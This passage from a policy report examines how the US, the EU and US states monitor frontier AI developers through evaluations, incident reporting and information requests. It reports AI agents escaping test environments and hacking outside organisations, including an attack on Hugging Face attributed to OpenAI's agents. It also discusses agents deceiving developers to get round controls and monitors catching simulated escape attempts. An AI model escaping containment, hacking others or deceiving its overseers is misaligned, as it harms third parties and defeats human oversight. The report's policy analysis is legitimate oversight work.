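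In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluations before public release, assessments afterwards and joint research. The Commerce Department said it had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to match the commerce secretary's instructions and Trump's AI action plan. Axios saw this as a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for innovation without guardrails.

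CAISI has carried out more than 40 assessments but published few of them. The total doesn't show how thorough the tests were, how many took place early enough to matter, or what any company did with the results. Chris Fall succeeded Collin Burns as director in May, though ABC News has described the centre as having no permanent leader.

### The June 2026 order on early access

The release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 alarmed officials. The model found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown software flaws across about 50 organisations, according to R&D World (2026). On 2 June Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system of early access for the government.

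The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. It also gave them the job of deciding how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". CAISI's parent agency, which had two years' experience of testing these companies' models, had only a consulting role. Conner's description of an unpublished framework for frontier models suggests that the agencies produced something, but outsiders can't see where they set the threshold.

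Participating developers discuss models still under development with officials to establish whether the models will be covered. They then give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners receive the model. Of these steps, the early discussions are most like monitoring, because they can begin before a developer has anything to release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reports that the order rules out compulsory licensing, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves American medicines.

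A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its announcement, so officials with 30 days' access would have started at least 12 days after them. If officials had been given 90 days, they could have started while the company was still preparing the model for its own staff, unless internal use began much earlier than anyone has reported.

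The order has two gaps for a monitoring unit. First, the 30 days count back from a release to partners, so a developer that kept a model only for its own research might never have to offer access. Second, the trigger is limited to cyber abilities. OpenAI restricted access to its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, in April because of biosecurity concerns, and a test of hacking skill might not flag such a model.

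### A gate that opens when time runs out

In the same week as the order, OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block the release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, concluded that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

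One tracker cited by R&D World put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. As a rough estimate, five developers releasing at that rate would produce about 37 models a year, nearly as many as CAISI has assessed in its history. If each evaluation occupied one team for 30 days, a team could do 12 a year, so CAISI would need at least three teams working without a break. With only two, about 13 of the 37 models would reach customers without a finished evaluation, which the law allows.

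Three teams would still be too few when companies release models at about the same time, as they tend to do when responding to each other. If four developers finished a model in the same week, one model would have to wait. This would probably happen when competition is most intense and safety plans are under the most strain.

Khan suggests a different default, such as a time-limited extension when CAISI is late. An extension would work well when many models arrive at once, because the teams could catch up in the next quiet month, but it wouldn't fix a permanent shortage of evaluators. With two teams and 37 models, the queue after a year would take more than six months to clear, and there would be heavy pressure to let models through. So the default matters less than whether the government has funded enough evaluators for the models it has decided to check.

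The June order creates no such duty, but its 30-day limit can have a similar effect. If officials are still testing after 30 days, a voluntary arrangement does not require the developer to wait.

Khan also questions who would write the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. There is no agreed way to measure this, and CAISI would depend partly on measurements that the developers supplied. Whoever defines the measurement has a large say in what counts as dangerous. CAISI needs industry's help because companies have most of the expertise, but it could publish its methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final decision for itself. Khan suggests that, for five developers, the government might do better to run the assessments itself than to build a new industry of certified private assessors.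 This would make it easier to use classified information about weapons and hacking in the tests, though agencies would still need clearances and channels for sharing it that don't yet exist.

Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, differed on blocking. It would let the government stop or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Such a block would not lift automatically, but the power to impose it would make the evaluator a regulator.

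### "I'm not going to outline what those tools are"

Some of what the US government says it does can't be checked. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Joseph Alm, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said the government was closely monitoring frontier labs' decisions about safety and was ready to step in if a lab went too far. When Cybersecurity Dive asked how the government would stop a lab from building something dangerous, he said there were many tools but he wouldn't describe them.

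Alm may have been telling the truth. American intelligence and security agencies have capabilities that they don't discuss publicly, and a government that wanted to deter a company might prefer to keep it uncertain. He also said that top officials had been "aggressive about their engagements" with AI executives, and that such conversations would do more to prevent crises than regulation would.

But the July attack on Hugging Face had happened only weeks before. Officials who were closely monitoring OpenAI's safety decisions either didn't know about it before Hugging Face disclosed it or knew and kept quiet. Conversations with executives can also fail to reveal problems that only engineers know about.

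Alm's claim is best treated as evidence that senior officials now want to be seen monitoring the labs. A legislator could learn more by asking, in a closed session if necessary, how many people do this work, what they receive from each company and when they last warned anyone.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to adopt. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack or gain unintended access to other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems. An outside auditor will also assess the controls, and an independent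 board committee will oversee the process and receive the reports.

The reports go no further than the board. A minister or monitoring unit that wanted to know what an auditor had found would have to ask the company, which could refuse. The accord could still help a monitoring unit indirectly, because each company would have documents and named people that officials could later ask for. The accord is voluntary, and it says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

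The accord's signatories differ from CAISI's partners. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but didn't sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but aren't among the five companies with announced CAISI agreements. Neither arrangement therefore gives anyone a complete view of the industry.

The administration and the companies set dates at a meeting on 3 December, CNA reported. Besides hiring auditors, the companies agreed to announce by 31 December how they would put the internal controls in place, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim to" meet by the same day. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, but can't yet judge how demanding the standards will be, because the companies are still to write them together. Working together also carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring point out that plaintiffs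 have already brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

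Under its charter, the Force will review how companies report hacks, breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it will also consider whether the law should require labs to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their safeguards. Officials have said, however, that industry will still primarily manage the risks.

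*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120-day period for producing its report. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. Members also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third subject could include whether developers' safety plans work, but the study is about risks in general, and nobody has said that it will assess individual companies. Members discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House's account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

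Three committees will do much of the work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported that Michael's deals with reporting and response, Kupor's with critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's with law enforcement. Michael's is the most relevant to contingency planning because he is to design a way for labs to give early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues".

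That list needs narrowing, because users try to jailbreak popular models all the time. If companies reported every attempt, a report about an agent that nobody can stop would arrive among thousands about trivial requests. A threshold would help, but defining one could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. The Force could avoid some of this delay by starting with a few events that everyone recognises, such as the theft of a model's weights.

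The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That week the Force's leaders also warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The warning shows that they want to hear about incidents quickly, which is a change because the government previously had no routine way of asking about them. It doesn't specify how many hours count as a delay, or what happens to a company that takes too long.

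Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. If a company calls the Force about an escaped agent, the Force's vice chairman could therefore later bring a case against it. Some threat of enforcement is useful because it gives companies a reason not to hide an incident. But a company's lawyers will want to review every sentence before it reports anything, which could delay the report by hours in an emergency. The Force could promise not to use a prompt and honest first report against the company, while leaving agencies free to punish concealment.

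Clayton has also cited the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as examples of how risk management could develop through dialogue. Both talk constantly with the firms they oversee, but those firms know that the regulator can demand documents if talks fail. The Force's members would have to rely on their own agencies for such powers.

In November the Justice Department set up a similarly named task force. It targets foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse or compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It may catch people who try to steal a model, but its announced job doesn't include monitoring what developers plan to build.

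Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, but its charter allows the president to extend it or move its functions to a permanent agency. The reporting system needs a permanent agency most urgently, because companies will have to know whom to call on 13 February. CAISI already knows the models and many of the people who build them, and CISA is used to taking reports of attacks. Either would need night staff and a clear line to someone who can make decisions. The Force currently has many such people among its members.

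## Regulators with legal powers to demand information: the European Union and US states

For almost fifteen months, the US government could legally require developers to report what they planned to train. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supply. The order applied to any company developing or planning a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Companies had to report current and planned training, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests.

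Because the duty covered planned training, officials could learn about a model before it existed. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a quarterly survey to collect the reports. A company would notify the bureau if it had done a training run above the threshold that quarter or planned one within the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

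The bureau never finalised the survey. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. There seems to be no public account of what officials learned from it. The European and state laws that now require reports are harder to cancel, because legislatures passed them.

### What a legal duty adds to an invitation

AISI and CAISI can ask a developer anything, but the developer can decline to answer or answer vaguely. Where the law requires answers, uncooperative companies have to answer the same questions as cooperative ones.

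A legal duty can also carry a penalty for false answers. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, the European maximum is about eleven days' revenue and the Californian one about 26 minutes'. The smaller fine may still have some effect, since a lawyer who has to approve a statement to a state government will probably check it first.

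Laws that require truthful disclosure also help employees, because someone who knows that the company has misled officials can then report an offence. This partly answers the complaint in *Right to Warn*. California gives special protection to staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and requires large developers to let them report concerns internally and anonymously. Other staff have to rely on more general laws. In Europe, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but a European court may not be able to do much for someone dismissed in San Francisco.

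Legal powers to demand information do not help officials understand the answers. Suppose a company truthfully reports that its monitors caught 97% of simulated escape attempts. Officials need to know who designed the attempts, whether the model recognised them as tests, and whether the same monitors cover the systems that staff actually use. If they don't ask, they will accept a misleading answer as a good one and never fine the company for it. Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the AI Office's staff work on safety. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes his work on the verification and control of AI systems.

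### The AI Act's powers, step by step

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission can learn of a model before its training ends. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

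Under Article 92, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" about internal testing, safeguards and procedures before it requests access to a model. This is the part of the Act most like the interviews a monitoring unit would conduct. But the dialogue is with the company, and the Act's provisions on it don't mention a right to question individual engineers.

The next step is a written request under Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. A company can answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they say. Because the fines for misleading answers apply to these requests, officials who hear something important in a dialogue should ask for it again in writing. They also have to connect each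 question to a duty in the Act, so it is harder to ask what a company will train next year than how it keeps test models contained.

If the documents aren't enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the officials do, so that the company can't see which weakness they are looking for. By contrast, Charnock and colleagues recommend voluntary assessments in which the developer would log what evaluators open.

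The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible check on independence, though it may count against some of the few people with relevant experience.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can warn the AI Office about a model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a warning, called a "qualified alert", needs a simple majority. A third of the members can ask the Commission to send a developer a request for information, but the AI Office can refuse. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but it creates a record that independent experts saw a danger, so the Commission would find it hard to explain inaction if the danger materialised.

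The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, mentioned these powers in September 2026 when asked about OpenAI's agents. Before fining a developer, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. In an urgent case, the Commission can act sooner and keep a model off the market if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage, though a developer that can't sell a model may still be able to use it.

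### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety and security. The other, about transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, so Borak's figure makes the safety inquiry look broader than it was.

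The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can ignore a simple request, and Mondaq describes a similar rule for certain AI systems. Article 91 has no such exception for general-purpose models. The developer "shall supply" the information under that article, so a company that ignored a request because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

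The safety requests covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. These topics come from remarks by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). They are useful for judging a safety plan, but none of them covers what a company intends to build next.

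In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the article, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. The companies could have refused a similar request from an institute that relied on voluntary cooperation. The requests don't mean that either company broke the law. Arab48 (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing the replies from the wider group.

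The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October. According to the European Commission, the panel discussed loss-of-control incidents, how far people can monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that help build better ones.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act, think this exclusion leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission disagrees. One of its officials, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules to testing but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU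 market.

If the official is right, the Commission can ask about a test environment once an agent has escaped from it, which helps with an investigation but provides little early warning. The Commission has a better argument for asking earlier if the company already sells other models in Europe, though a court may eventually have to decide. Such a company must manage the systemic risks of those models, and poor containment of a new model may suggest that it isn't managing them well.

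Even a regulator with an undisputed right of access can fail to get access when two governments disagree. The EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. A European fine wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic would still have needed US permission.

### What the Code of Practice requires

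The Act describes developers' duties only in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Meta declined, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

Developers that sign the safety chapter must send the AI Office their safety framework within five working days of adopting it. When they put a model on the market, they must send a "Model Report" on its risks and safeguards. They can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if they have good reason and submit an interim version. They must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. As Charnock and colleagues note, the Code also requires independent outside evaluators, which gives officials a second opinion to compare with the company's.

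In the framework, the company must estimate when it will have a model riskier than any it has now, based on risk levels that it defines itself. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain it. A monitoring unit could score these estimates the same way as its own staff's forecasts. But a company that sets its risk levels far apart will seldom cross one, so officials should also ask for shorter-term predictions.

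The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates and a final report. If the five-day deadline applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July, five days after it found that its own agents were probably responsible. The details did not become public until 26 August.

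### What California, New York and Illinois collect

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

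Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The office mostly deals with earthquakes, floods and wildfires. It must limit access to staff who need to see the summaries. The law doesn't require anyone to judge whether a summary is convincing, and it doesn't give the office a power like the one in Article 91 to demand the full assessment.

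Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and the office must review these reports. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow. A loss of control or a theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or injury. An agent deceiving its developer to get round controls counts if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly have argued that the Hugging Face attack met none of these conditions, although it was the kind of warning that officials most need.

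New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows California's approach, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which has experience questioning companies about their internal controls because it supervises banks and insurers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

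| | EU AI Office | California's emergency office | New York's new office |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it receives | Frameworks, Model Reports, incident reports and answers to its requests | Summaries of internal-use assessments, and incident reports | Much the same as California |
| Who reads it | Safety and enforcement staff, with help from outside experts | Emergency officials | Staff in a financial regulator |
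| Own judgement | Assesses compliance and may evaluate a model | Must review incident reports but needn't assess the summaries | Has the job of assessing large developers |
| What it may publish | Findings, without business secrets | A yearly report from 2027 on incidents, with no companies named | A yearly report |

None of the three has to estimate the probability that a company's safety plan will work. New York's office could come closest because its job includes assessing developers, but it will need staff who can evaluate the documents developers submit as well as check that they arrived on time.

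Illinois's SB 315 relies on outside auditors instead. From 2028, large developers must hire a third party every year to check whether they have complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. That section, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, also requires a framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. An auditor could therefore find that a company had fully complied even if its safeguards were weak. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which creates conflicts of interest.

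California legislators have also considered outside certification. Under SB 813, introduced in 2025, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers that took part would get some protection in lawsuits. This protection would attract developers but also encourage them to look for the most lenient certifier.

### Six months of internal use

Suppose a company in San Francisco starts using a powerful new model in its own research on 1 January 2027 and releases it worldwide on 1 July. The company has revenue of several billion dollars and already sells other models in Europe.

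| Law | What officials would receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| US survey proposed in 2024 | Notice of the training run, then answers to questions | Before training, if the company had planned it by the previous quarterly notice |
| AI Act and Code | Notice that the model will cross the EU threshold, then a Model Report | Notice during training; report in July 2027 |
| SB 53 | Summaries of any assessment of internal use | Around the end of March and June 2027, or on the company's own schedule |
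| RAISE Act | Similar summaries, if the model operates at least partly in New York | Similar |
| SB 315 | No audit during the six months | From 2028 |

The survey that the US government abandoned would have given the earliest useful warning. Months before anybody used the model, officials could have asked what it was for and how the company would contain it.

Of the laws in force, SB 53 covers the case most clearly, but much of what officials learn, and when, depends on the company. If it reports every three months, officials might first read about the model after staff have used it for three months, and if it reports every six months, they might not hear of it until its release. The law requires summaries of "any" assessment, so a company that assesses less has less to send. The company must follow its published framework, but it can write one that promises few assessments. A short summary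 might also omit that the model was helping to train its successor, and California's office has no specific power to ask about this.

The AI Office could ask much better questions if the AI Act applied. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers developers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company that intends to release its model in Europe would have to notify the Commission during training, but would not have to submit a Model Report until July. A company that never intended to release the model could argue that neither requirement applied to it.

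Internal use alone is arguably enough for a model to count as placed on the EU market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system that it puts into service. Models used only for internal processes are exempt, unless they pose systemic risk. However, the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union". The Commission therefore has a reasonable case if a developer's staff in Dublin can log in to the model, but a much weaker one if only staff in San Francisco can, even though the model is equally dangerous. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could keep its European staff on an older model.

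California and EU officials could partly fix this by comparing the information they receive. The California officials would know that the model was in use, and the EU officials might have the power to ask about it. But SB 53's provision on sharing incident reports names state and federal bodies, not foreign regulators, and the public can't request the summaries. The simplest improvement would be for California to require companies to notify officials within a few days of starting to use a much more capable model internally, and to let officials ask questions about it.

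### Burden, overlap and secrets

Answering regulators' questions seems a modest burden for companies of this size, though they object that reporting takes time from people who could be making systems safer. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its quarterly survey would take about 5,000 hours a year and expected no more than 15 companies to qualify. With 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. Evaluations and audits are a larger burden, and it is easy to underestimate the hours that engineers spend with lawyers before a company answers. Revenue thresholds such as California's exempt small companies from most of this work.

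The complaint that these laws overlap is fairer. After a single break-in by an agent, a developer might have to report to New York within three days, the European Union within five and California within fifteen, and each law may define the incident differently. The staff preparing these reports are also trying to find out what the agent did. The authorities could reduce the problem by agreeing on one short form for the first report. SB 53 already allows California to accept a federal reporting rule that is roughly as strict as its own, or stricter.

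The Trump administration wants fewer state rules, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. A single national disclosure requirement would be easier for companies to follow and could cover models in every state. But if courts struck down the state laws before Congress passed a replacement, American officials would again depend on what companies chose to tell them.

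The most serious objection is that an office holding several developers' risk assessments, or details of how to defeat their safeguards, is an attractive target for spies. California exempts the reports it receives from public records requests and lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. The Commission must protect business secrets, and any experts it appoints need adequate security. These rules reduce the danger but can't remove it, so officials should avoid collecting what they don't need. They could also examine a model's weights on the developer's computers instead of taking a copy.

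Governments can also keep too much secret. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recognises that the US government may want to hide some frontier capabilities temporarily so that it has time to respond. It suggests that a body such as CAISI receive sensitive information and pass it to the agencies that can use it. But it also sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive facts, because outsiders could then help respond and other countries would have less reason for suspicion. Delaying publication would often satisfy both aims. For example, if a model can break into hospital systems, officials can warn the hospitals first and publish the finding after the hospitals have had time to fix the flaws.
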